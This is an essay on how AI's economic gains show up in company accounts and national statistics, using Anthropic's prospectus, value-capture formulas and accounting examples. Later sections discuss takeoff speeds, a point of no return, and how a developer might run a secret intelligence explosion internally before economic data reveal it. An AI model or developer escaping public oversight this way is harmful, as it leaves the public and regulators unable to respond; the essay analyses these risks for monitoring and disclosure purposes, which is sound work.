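Suppose a bank pays staff $1 million a year to review loan documents, then replaces them with an AI service that costs $100,000 a year. The bank saves $900,000 a year. If competition forces it to cut its fees by $700,000, borrowers get most of the saving and the bank keeps $200,000. The staff lose $1 million a year in pay until they find other work.

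The developer receives $100,000 and passes most of it on. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its costs included $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for personnel, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. If the developer spent its revenue in the same proportions, about $55,000 would go on computing and it would lose about $4,000 overall. Its accounts would not show that the bank and its borrowers were $900,000 better off.

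Cloud companies, which rent out computing, in turn pay chipmakers. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost. Chipmakers' profits therefore rose first. Nvidia earned $72.9 billion in the year to January 2025, when Anthropic's annual revenue was under $400 million.

Chipmakers' profits measure spending on AI, though, and investors can pay for chips that never replace anybody's work. In Anthropic's case, customers seem to have covered most of the costs so far. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

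### The small share that innovators usually keep

*Value capture* is the share of an innovation's total benefit that its developer keeps as profit. Nordhaus's 2004 paper *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* estimated that innovators in the US business sector kept about 2.2% of the benefits of new technology between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to buyers through lower prices.

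Two estimates produce this figure. Innovators keep about 7% of the benefit at first, and that share shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals catch up. If the benefit itself stays constant for ever, the innovator's share of its lifetime value is

$$\text{share kept} = a \times \frac{r}{r+\lambda}$$

where a is the initial share, λ is the rate at which it shrinks, and r is the annual discount on future benefits. With a at 7%, λ at 20% and r at 9%, the result is 2.2%.

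One can therefore infer little about the total gain from a developer's profit without also knowing the share it keeps. A developer that earned $22 billion over the life of a model would have created $1 trillion of benefits at Nordhaus's rate, but only $44 billion if it kept half.

AI developers might keep a larger share of the gains than earlier innovators did. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so there are fewer potential imitators. Developers also charge mainly by use, so their income grows with the amount of work their models do. Usage-based charges made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

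A developer might also use AI to improve its AI and stay ahead of rivals for longer. Mowshowitz reads this as Anthropic's core business plan. The company told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

But a longer lead isn't enough by itself. If the innovator's share shrank by 5% a year instead of 20%, the formula would give the innovator 4.5% of the benefits. To keep roughly a third, a developer would also need to start with about half, by charging customers half of what the AI is worth to them. That is difficult when a rival sells something similar.

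Prices have been falling. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, about a tenth less than it would have grown without them.

Low prices also make revenue hard to interpret. US employers pay roughly $16 trillion a year in wages and benefits. If AI did a tenth of that work and developers charged a fifth of what the workers had been paid, developers would take in $320 billion a year, far more than Anthropic's revenue. If they charged 2%, like the AI supplier in the earlier law firm example, they would take in $32 billion. Anthropic's annualised sales in the third quarter of 2026 were already more than twice that.

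### How a successful developer can lose money every year

Suppose a developer spends $10 million training its first model. The next year, the model earns $20 million after the cost of running it for customers. Every later model also earns twice its training cost in the year after training, and then becomes obsolete. But each new model costs five times as much to train as the last.

| Year | Earned by last year's model | Spent training the next model | Reported result | Result if each model's cost counts in the year it sells |
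|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $10 million | −$10 million | $0 |
| 2 | $20 million | $50 million | −$30 million | +$10 million |
| 3 | $100 million | $250 million | −$150 million | +$50 million |
| 4 | $500 million | $1,250 million | −$750 million | +$250 million |

In this example, every model brings in twice what it cost, yet the company's reported loss grows fivefold a year from the second year on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used a similar example to explain AI developers' losses.

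In general, if last year's model cost C, earns m times its cost, and the next model costs g times as much, then

$$\text{reported result} = C\,(m - g)$$

The company reports a loss whenever g is larger than m, however profitable each model is. It first reports a profit when its training costs stop growing so fast. If it spent $1,250 million on training again in year 5, it would earn $2,500 million from the previous model and report a profit of $1,250 million. An outsider might conclude that AI had just become profitable, although the only change was that the company had stopped increasing its training spending.

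A developer whose models were about to fail would report the same losses, so losses are consistent with both success and failure. If the model trained in year 4 turned out to be useless, the accounts for year 4 would still show a loss of $750 million, and the failure would appear in the accounts only in year 5.

The reported losses follow from an accounting rule. US companies generally have to count research as an expense in the year they pay for it, even if they expect it to bring in money for years. BEA has treated research and development as investment in the national accounts since 2013, so the spending adds to GDP when it happens, and its cost reduces profits gradually as the asset wears out or becomes obsolete. Applying that treatment to the example would give something close to the last column of the table.

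The national accounts solve only part of this problem. BEA values companies' in-house research at cost, so a failed training run counts as much as an equally expensive successful one. BEA also has to assume how long the results stay useful. If it spread the cost of a model over five years and the model was obsolete after one, official profits would be too high at first.

### Anthropic's prospectus

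A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gave outsiders their first detailed view of its finances. The company's results for a single six-month period look very different depending on the measure.

| Measure, January to June 2026 | Result | What it covers |
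|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | Sales |
| Operating result | −$693 million | Revenue minus the cost of running the business, including research |
| Adjusted operating result | +$1.62 billion | The same, but without share-based pay and non-cash donations |
| Operating cash flow | +$3.93 billion | Cash received minus cash paid, which depends partly on when bills fall due |
| Net result | −$80.7 billion | The operating result plus financial gains and losses |

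The net loss has little to do with the cost of AI. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that $72.4 billion of it came mainly from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If investors lend a company $1 billion through such notes and its shares then triple in value, the right to those shares is worth about $3 billion. The company has to record the extra $2 billion as a loss, although it pays out no cash. Franzen identifies a further $8.72 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments.

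Anthropic reported one of the largest half-year losses in corporate history because investors raised their valuation of the company. Holders of such notes can report a gain for the same reason. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its investments in Anthropic, while Anthropic had a net loss of $12.1 billion. National accounts leave these revaluations out of corporate profits.

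The operating result is more informative, but it has switched between profit and loss twice this year. Anthropic lost about $1.7 billion in the first quarter and earned $974 million in the second, which *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) describes as its first operating profit. In the third quarter it lost $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. Rijo quotes the company as attributing the loss to $5.0 billion of computing bought on expensive short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

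The developer in the training example spends $2.50 on training for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic was close to that ratio in early 2025, when it spent $2.51 per dollar of revenue on computing of all kinds. By the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its computing costs, so the example fits the company less well now than it did in early 2025.

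Treating training as investment could still turn Anthropic's operating loss of $0.7 billion in the first half of 2026 into a profit. Korinek and McKelvey assumed that half of all AI computing goes to training and research. If that holds for Anthropic, about $4.5 billion of its computing costs in that period would count as investment. If each model lasts a year, the company would instead deduct half of its computing costs from a year earlier, or about $1.2 billion, which would give it a profit of about $2.6 billion. The calculation is rough, but it shows that an accounting choice can change the result by several times the reported loss.

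Profit may also understate Anthropic's success because the company doesn't have to maximise profit. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Such a company could decide to charge less or give more away, leaving its customers with gains it could have kept.

### How much computing has Anthropic promised to buy?

Press estimates of what Anthropic has agreed to spend on computing range from $269 billion to almost $900 billion. The October prospectus left the total blank, so reporters probably added up the contracts they could find. The lowest estimate, in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, covers only three suppliers. Anthropic published its own total in an amended prospectus on 2 November.

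| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rijo, October | At least $269 billion | Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| Tully | $630 billion | Seven contracts, 70% of them non-cancellable by value |
| Parekh, from a draft | Up to $750 billion | Known contracts and up to $150 billion under negotiation |
| Mowshowitz | Roughly $800 billion | Computing commitments in the October prospectus |
| Anthropic, November | $895.4 billion | All purchase and lease commitments, including some signed after September |

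The largest figure, $895.4 billion in commitments, is incomplete and only partly binding. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of it belongs to contracts that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments because those contracts don't fix an amount.

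About $447.5 billion of the total covers the period to 2030. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. If revenue stayed at the last quarter's level, it would total $67.8 billion over a year, less than these payments. Williams concludes that the company needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending.

The commitments show that Anthropic expects enormous demand. They also give its suppliers a claim on much of its future revenue, whether or not it ever makes a large profit. They are weak evidence about how much work AI will replace, because Anthropic could be wrong about demand.

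### OpenAI, Google and SpaceX

OpenAI is still a private company and doesn't publish accounts. In *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, Forlini (2026) expects OpenAI to publish its prospectus in 2027. Until then, outsiders must rely on leaks and executives' remarks. In August, for example, finance chief Sarah Friar told investors that OpenAI now makes more money from businesses than from consumers.

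Microsoft reported that its stake in OpenAI reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, which implied that OpenAI lost more than $11 billion in those three months. As the training example shows, such a loss could have come from a failing business or from one building a much larger model.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, publishes full accounts, but outsiders cannot calculate its profit or loss from AI because AI runs through most of its business. When an AI answer keeps someone on Google Search, the benefit appears as advertising revenue. The cloud division rents computing to Anthropic and also sells access to Claude, so some of its profit comes from a competitor's model. Alphabet groups the cost of developing general AI models with other central corporate expenses.

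SpaceX, the rocket company, also develops the Grok models. In October it reported its first profit since listing on the stock market, which Parekh attributes to its AI business. But that business also includes renting out computers. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029, or $3.75 billion a quarter, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as reported by SiliconANGLE (2026). The profit may therefore reflect demand for Claude rather than Grok's success.

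These links also make it easy to count the same money twice. If a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays SpaceX $55 of it for computing, the two companies report $155 of revenue between them. Value added avoids the problem, but companies don't publish it.

The largest deals also don't always appear in the suppliers' accounts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that Google's contract with Anthropic is visible only as part of a cloud backlog worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The SpaceX contract is smaller, but investors could read its terms because it mattered more to SpaceX.

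### Where official statistics lose track of profits

BEA's corporate profit figures cover private companies, so in principle they should include what OpenAI earns. But the reliable information comes from tax returns, which reach BEA about two years late. Until then, its estimates depend heavily on the accounts of listed companies.

The breakdown by industry is also too coarse. BEA assigns all of a company's profit to the industry of its main activity, so if SpaceX counts as an aerospace company, its income from AI appears as aerospace profit. Anthropic's registration statement lists the company under code 7372, which covers prepackaged software. Any jump in its profits would be combined with the profits of companies that sell accounting programs and video games.

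Profits may also appear in another country. A model is a set of files, so a developer can transfer the foreign rights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Suppose a US developer transfers these rights to an Irish subsidiary, which collects $10 billion from foreign customers and has $2 billion of costs. The $8 billion profit counts towards Irish GDP, even if everyone who built the model works in San Francisco. US corporate profits still include it, but as income from the rest of the world, which BEA doesn't divide by industry.

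Such transfers can greatly distort a small country's statistics. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved intellectual property there. In response, the Irish statistics office created a modified measure of national income that removes much of the distortion.

Even a statistical agency that had collected perfect data might be unable to publish it. US law forbids agencies to release figures that would reveal an individual company's information, and they test for this with formulas. A common one, the p-percent rule, applies to a total T in which the two largest companies contribute x₁ and x₂. The agency withholds the total if

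$$T - x_1 - x_2 < \frac{p}{100}\,x_1$$

Suppose an industry consists of three AI developers with sales of $60 billion, $30 billion and $4 billion. If the agency published the $94 billion total, the second company could subtract its own sales and work out that the largest sells at most $64 billion, which is within 7% of the true figure. If p is 10, the agency has to withhold the total, because the third company's $4 billion is less than $6 billion, which is 10% of the largest company's sales. It may also have to withhold the figure for a neighbouring industry, so that nobody can recover the missing number by subtraction.

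The rule hardly affects broad totals such as all corporate profits. It matters most for small industries dominated by one or two companies, so figures for a new category of AI developers would be hardest to publish when one developer was taking most of the gains.

### Are the firms that use AI making more money?

If developers pass on most of the gains, those gains may appear in their customers' profits, but there is little evidence of this. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, and that share has not been growing. In the previous year's survey, most of the companies that saw an effect put it at less than 5% of operating profit.

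An effect of that size would be hard to find in national data. Suppose that US companies resemble McKinsey's respondents, that the 37% earn 37% of all profits, and that AI accounts for a full 5% of what they earn. AI's share would then be 1.85% of corporate profits, or about $75 billion out of roughly $4 trillion a year. Total profits can change by more than that from one quarter to the next.

The flat figure has several possible explanations. AI may not be saving companies much yet, which would fit the small productivity gains so far. Companies may be saving money but passing it on to customers, like the bank that cut its fees, in which case customers would benefit but shareholders would not. Managers may also find it hard to say what profit would have been without AI, especially when staff use the time it saves to do slightly better work. McKinsey's question can't distinguish between these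 explanations.

Researchers would need to track both prices and profits to tell whether a firm passed all its savings from AI on to customers or had no savings to pass on. A survey that covers only profits would show no gain from AI in either case.

### Would stock listings and competition expose hidden profits?

There is a good argument that no developer could quietly capture a large part of the economy's gains, because developers need so much money that they are turning to public investors. Anthropic completed its share offering on 20 November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the offering at $81.3 billion, which leaves out the extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June.

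A listed company must publish quarterly results and audited annual accounts, and it can face lawsuits or prosecution if it misleads investors. One company's disclosures can also reveal another's finances. SpaceX's prospectus showed how much Anthropic was paying SpaceX, and it came out five months before Anthropic's own prospectus. Managers also usually want to report success, because it raises the value of their shares.

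These rules make revenue hard to hide, but a developer can legally eliminate its profit by spending everything it earns on training the next model. If Anthropic's revenue reached $500 billion a year and it spent the whole surplus on research, it would report no profit, but anyone could see its revenue and research spending. Disclosure is therefore most useful to people who look at sales and computing costs as well as profit.

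Competition should limit what developers can keep, because if one earned an unusually wide margin, a rival could take its customers by charging less. Forlini cites reports that software engineers have moved towards OpenAI's models after a series of price cuts, and that Anthropic has responded with cuts and discounts. Forlini also quotes Jonathan Tower, a venture capitalist, who worries that investors take AI's enormous potential as a sign that the companies building it will make money.

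Competition between developers is a strong reason to doubt that they are capturing most of the gains now. That reason would be weaker if one developer moved far ahead, since customers would then have no close substitute. Competition moves gains from developers to customers, but this doesn't make them easier to see, because they often take the form of lower prices, which official statistics may fail to record. Low developer profits could therefore mean either that the technology does little or that it does a great deal very cheaply.

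Listing rules are also of limited help when a developer keeps its best AI for its own use, because it then has no sales of that AI to disclose.

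## Could a developer use powerful AI internally without economic data showing it?

A developer can profit from AI that it never sells, and such AI might change the world before it earns anything. AI researchers have disagreed since at least 2018 about whether faster economic growth would come early enough to serve as a warning.

### Would growth speed up first?

Researchers use *takeoff* for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines a slow takeoff in economic terms, as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year and takes about 23 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth.

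Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best one, so somebody usually builds it first. Slightly worse AI would still be immensely useful, so companies would put it to work, and the economy would already be growing very fast when better AI arrived. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

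Historical data provides only a weak check. AI Impacts, a research group, used estimates of past world output to test whether each doubling came after an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. It found two apparent exceptions, one between 4000 and 3000 BC, but output estimates for that period are little better than guesses.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could also improve steadily yet have little effect on total output until shortly before it transformed the economy. Suppose AI produces 1% of output and the rest of the economy grows by 2% a year. If AI's output triples every year, total growth is 4% in the first year, 18% in the third and 87% in the fifth, which barely counts as a slow takeoff. If AI's output grows tenfold every year, total growth is 11% in the first year, 83% in the second and over 400% in the third. This is a fast takeoff, and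 anyone watching GDP would have about a year's warning.

### Could decisive events come before growth?

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that the most important events could happen before growth accelerates at all. He is concerned with the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. His argument has three steps:

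1. Faster growth would be an effect of new AI capabilities, so it would come some time after them.
2. The point of no return would also be an effect of AI capabilities, but perhaps of different ones, and after a different delay.
3. Nobody has shown that the two sets of capabilities and the two delays match, so there is no good reason to expect both events at about the same time.

Speeding up the whole economy might well take longer than seizing political or military power. Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. To speed up the economy, companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms, and regulation may hold them back.

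Early systems may also cost too much for ordinary work. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, well over a hundred times what an average US worker costs. No firm would use it to replace an accountant, but a government or political movement might pay that much for one brilliant strategist. Finally, the owners of the technology may hoard it. In a cold war between superpowers, most of the world's best AI research might not be for sale.

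His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world growth didn't pick up strongly until about 1850. Anyone who had waited for world output to accelerate would have noticed the change long after most of the conquests.

Christiano objected to this example. Growth does seem to have sped up earlier in some of the conquering countries. On one set of estimates, Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that output in the most advanced countries would be a better guide than world output, and that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

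Critics also point out that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be dangerous, so it should have some economic effect before it becomes dangerous. Kokotajlo replies that growth would accelerate only after AI had automated an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30%, and that by then it could probably do some of the dangerous ones too.

Christiano's other objection is that he expects AI products to spread much faster than earlier technologies did, so companies could deploy each generation and raise output before a much better one appeared. The record so far is mixed. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users by early 2025, little more than two years after its release, but only a quarter of US businesses were using AI by late 2026, and US output growth is still near its historical average.

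GDP is concrete, and even a poor measure may be better than none. Kokotajlo would rather have an imprecise definition that captures what matters, though he accepts the market value of leading AI companies as a significantly better measure than world output. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, so they can rise years before a technology produces much, or because those expectations are wrong.

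Kokotajlo thinks GDP growth could accelerate before, after or at the same time as the point of no return. Ordinary GDP growth is therefore weak evidence that powerful AI doesn't exist, especially if its owner isn't selling it.

### Why keep the best model in-house?

*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own AI system inside the company, whether or not it also sells the system. For example, Google's engineers have a coding assistant that is trained on the company's own data and that outsiders can't buy, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025).

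A developer's strongest motive for keeping a model internal is probably to speed up its own AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) argues that a developer able to replace and multiply its own researchers could gain far more from doing so than from selling access. If it sold the same model, its rivals could speed up their research too.

Another reason a developer might keep its AI for internal use is that chips serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one researcher suggests that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. If developers charge customers 1.5 times what their computing costs, as Korinek and McKelvey assumed, the same $100,000 would bring in $150,000 of sales.

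That study interviewed a small sample of 25 AI researchers, of whom 20 gave a clear answer on whether developers would release models that could greatly speed up AI research. Of those 20, half expected developers to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government. People who expected secrecy mostly mentioned competition and scarce computing power. Those who expected release mostly mentioned money, because developers have to show investors that revenue is growing.

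A developer could also use its best model to make money in another industry. In financial trading, an advantage in predicting prices loses value when several firms share it, because they all buy the same underpriced shares and push the price up. Suppose a model finds trades worth $10 billion a year to a single firm. If the developer sells access to ten firms, competition between them might cut the total to $2 billion, and the developer might collect a tenth of that in fees. It would then earn $200 million a year, compared with $10 billion from trading for itself.

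A similar argument applies to drug discovery. A developer that finds a promising molecule can patent it and keep the profit, but would earn only a fee for the search if it sold access to its model.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would work in most industries. Trading firms have private data, fast connections to exchanges and years of experience, and developing drugs requires laboratories and trials. In the interview study, one researcher at a leading AI company thought developers had "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world because they know so little about other fields. A developer can also compromise by selling a weaker model and keeping the best one.

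### Where would the income appear?

Trading firms earn $200 billion a year in net trading revenue, by one rough estimate, and the largest firm may earn up to $50 billion. The table compares a developer that matched the largest firm with one that took over the whole industry.

| Compared with | $50 billion a year | $200 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Trading industry's net revenue | 25% | 100% |
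| US corporate profits, about $4 trillion | 1.25% | 5% |
| Anthropic's revenue at its latest quarterly rate, $68 billion | 74% | Nearly three times as much |

Total corporate profits would be a poor indicator. They can change by more than $50 billion from one quarter to the next, and the developer would mostly be taking income from other trading firms, so the total might hardly change. BEA's main measure of profits would capture even less. BEA doesn't treat gains from buying shares and selling them at a higher price as income from production, so it excludes them from both that measure and GDP. It does count what market makers earn for standing ready to buy and sell, because that is payment for a service.

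The company's own accounts would be much more revealing. If Anthropic earned another $50 billion a year, the increase would be obvious in its accounts. US rules also generally require a listed company to report a separately managed business on its own once it brings in at least 10% of total revenue. At a company of Anthropic's size, a trading business would reach that threshold at about $7.5 billion a year. At a company with $400 billion of other revenue, it could bring in about $44 billion before reaching the threshold.

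A private developer wouldn't have to publish accounts. If it managed at least $100 million of US-listed shares, it would have to disclose its holdings every quarter, but those disclosures omit short positions (bets that a price will fall) and anything bought and sold within the quarter. Other trading firms might notice their profits shrinking without knowing who was taking them.

Income from drugs would arrive more slowly and be easier to see. Human trials take years, and companies must register most of the later ones publicly, so outsiders would know about a promising drug long before it earned anything. If the developer licensed its discoveries to a pharmaceutical company, that company would probably announce the deal.

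Developers have started to enter these industries. Some work with trading firms, and Anthropic has bought Coefficient Bio, which could help it discover drugs. Alphabet owns Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs with AI, but Alphabet combines its results with those of self-driving cars and other businesses in a category called Other Bets. None of this is evidence of large hidden profits. Usage charges made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, which leaves at most $3.3 billion for subscriptions and everything else it sold.

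### What if the AI only does research?

A developer that uses AI to build better AI may earn no income from that work for a long time. If the AI used $500 million of computing to do research that would once have required $5 billion in salaries, statisticians would record $500 million of investment in the national accounts, because they value such research at cost.

The missing output could be large for the company but tiny relative to the national economy. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview, which the company used internally before announcing it. Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. If the reported gain applied to all its staff, the extra work would have cost another $9.5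 billion at the same rates, or $19 billion over a year. If BEA counted all of it, US GDP would be about 0.06% higher.

Even that is probably too much, since people often overestimate how much AI helps them and the staff had Mythos for only part of the period. Employment data wouldn't help either, because if a developer replaced 10,000 of its own employees in one month, the loss would be less than a tenth of the payroll survey's margin of error.

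### How far ahead are unreleased models?

Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Stix and colleagues also mention Voice Engine, a speech model that OpenAI finished in late 2022 and made public in early 2024. They cite an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT six months before ChatGPT's release.

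AI Frontiers reported that in August 2025 OpenAI had a model that had reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition, but that it would not release for months. Such cases don't show a steady trend, however. Until recently, internal models were rarely much better than public ones.

That seems to have changed in 2026. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February and had not released it publicly four months later. The post argues that such delays are dangerous if the developer keeps using the model to build its successor, because the public has less time to understand and respond to new capabilities.

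The most recent evidence is an Axios report, relayed by 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告：内部AI模型能力过于强大，无法安全发布* (2026), based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both companies had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones. The companies were struggling to establish that the models were safe enough to release, and people were debating whether to keep future models internal permanently.

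Outsiders can check some of what these models do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to help work out how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. Neither achievement would register in GDP, because nobody bought the proofs.

The people who spoke to Axios gave safety, not profits from trading or research, as the reason for holding models back. The reason makes little difference to economic data, because the developer's best AI has no paying customers either way. A delay also hides more progress when research is faster. At twice the current speed, a four-month delay would hide as much as an eight-month delay does now.

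### Could a very rapid advance go unseen for months?

An *intelligence explosion* is a hypothetical period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that AI soon surpasses people in every important field. The forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a company could finance one privately and complete it within a few months, before most outsiders understood what was happening. Its author considers this somewhat unlikely but plausible.

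The post's guess is that the advance would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, within a full range of $70 million to $2 trillion. For comparison, private investors and lenders put the equivalent of $21 billion into the Channel Tunnel, energy companies spent $54 billion on the Gorgon gas project in Australia, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. A developer could also keep selling weaker models to help pay for the work.

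Money now looks like less of an obstacle than it did at the time of the post. Before its share offering, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the money it had raised, more than the top of the $10 billion to $100 billion range. Much of that must go to suppliers, but they provide the computing that the research would need.

Investors constrain a listed company more strongly, because it can't mislead them about its business. Anthropic has already warned investors that AI may soon dramatically accelerate its progress. The public can learn from such a warning that this may be happening, but not how fast or how far it has gone.

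Data centres and their electricity use are hard to hide. Their purpose is much less obvious, because the same chips can serve customers or do research, and a developer would have built most of its data centres before the rapid advance began. An outsider could try to calculate whether a company had far more computing than its customers needed, but developers don't publish enough about how much computing each model uses and how many people use it. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose, at least to regulators, what share of their internal computing goes to models used inside the company.

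Customers would notice if a developer diverted computing power away from them. If Anthropic diverted a fifth of the computing power that serves its customers and lost a fifth of its sales, its revenue would fall by $3.4 billion a quarter. However, it could free up computing power by serving customers more efficiently. On Korinek and McKelvey's estimates, customers content with last year's quality would cost about a sixteenth as much to serve. More demanding customers might leave for a rival.

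Staff are likely to give the first warning, as the people who spoke to Axios did. Such warnings can come months before any official figure, but they rarely include numbers that anyone can check, and outsiders may dismiss them as hype.

Rivals would also limit how long a lead lasted. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one developer jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. On Epoch AI's index of overall ability, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models* finds a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six on public ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen.

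All these figures compare released models. If a developer's internal model is six months ahead of its public one, an open-weight model four months behind the public one is ten months behind the internal one. Rivals also learn a lot by studying released models, but they can't study one that stays inside the company. They could still make the same discoveries independently or hire people who know about them. Competition therefore makes a long secret lead unlikely, but it does less to prevent a lead of a few months.

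Most economic data would arrive too late to help. Suppose the advance began on 1 January and lasted four months. BEA would publish its first estimate of first-quarter GDP at the end of April, and a listed developer would probably publish its accounts between late April and mid-May. The accounts might show higher spending on computing, but that would look like the increases of earlier quarters. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But according to Charnock and colleagues, the law doesn't specify what developers must disclose about the models involved.

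Keeping the best AI internal for years would be much harder. Anthropic, for example, owes its suppliers about $70 billion in a single year. Research results alone wouldn't pay bills that large, so a developer would have to sell weaker models, earn tens of billions of dollars in other industries or keep raising money from investors, who would want to know what they were funding.

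## Which measurements would reveal large-scale automation earliest?

When a company automates its help desk, the signs appear in a rough order. First, other companies have to build data centres. The company then buys an AI service, sends calls to it and stops replacing the agents who leave. After that, its payroll shrinks and its sales per employee rise, and profit and productivity figures change months later. The earliest signs tend to be the weakest evidence, because a company can pay for AI without automating anything.

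| Measurement | What rapid automation would do | Delay | What else could move it | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term real interest rates | Raise them, if investors expect much faster growth | None | Wars, tariffs, government debt, central banks | Public |
| Computing capacity | Raise it in advance | Months | Speculative building, training of new models | Cloud companies, chipmakers, AI developers |
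| Electricity use | Raise it near data centres | A day for regional totals, about two months by type of customer | Weather, electric cars, new factories | Utilities, grid operators, federal energy statisticians |
| AI usage logs | Increase the number of whole tasks that workers hand over | None for the developer, months for everyone else | Customers switching between developers | AI developers |
| Spending on AI services | Raise it at firms that then hire less | About a month from company-card records, over 18 months from official surveys | Price cuts, subscriptions that nobody uses | Expense-management companies, Census Bureau |
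| Hiring by age and occupation | Lower it, first for beginners in exposed work | Five weeks to nine months | Interest rates, earlier over-hiring | State agencies, payroll companies |
| Payroll records | Reduce jobs in exposed occupations | About six weeks | Outsourcing, a changing mix of clients | ADP and similar companies |
| Business formation | Produce more new firms, with fewer planning to hire | Weeks | Tax rules, laid-off people working for themselves | Census Bureau |
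| Tax receipts | Shift them from wages to profits | A day for tax withheld from pay, months for company tax | Tax cuts, bonuses | Treasury |
| Revenue per employee | Raise it, unless prices collapse | Months, since many firms publish headcount once a year | Inflation, outsourcing, mergers | Companies |

Hiring is probably the best compromise between speed and relevance. Goldschlag explains in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that US employers must report each new hire to a state directory within 20 days, and that states send the records to a national directory at least twice a month. A sudden drop in hiring could therefore be visible in about five weeks. The national directory doesn't record occupations, though, so it could show that call-centre companies were hiring fewer people but not whether they were hiring fewer agents.

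Job postings are an even faster measure but harder to interpret. Revelio Labs finds that postings per hire have risen for six years, so the same number of postings now leads to fewer hires. It also warns that employers may cut hiring in exposed occupations because of what they expect AI to do, before they have adopted it. A fall in postings could therefore be an early sign of automation or the result of a mistaken forecast.

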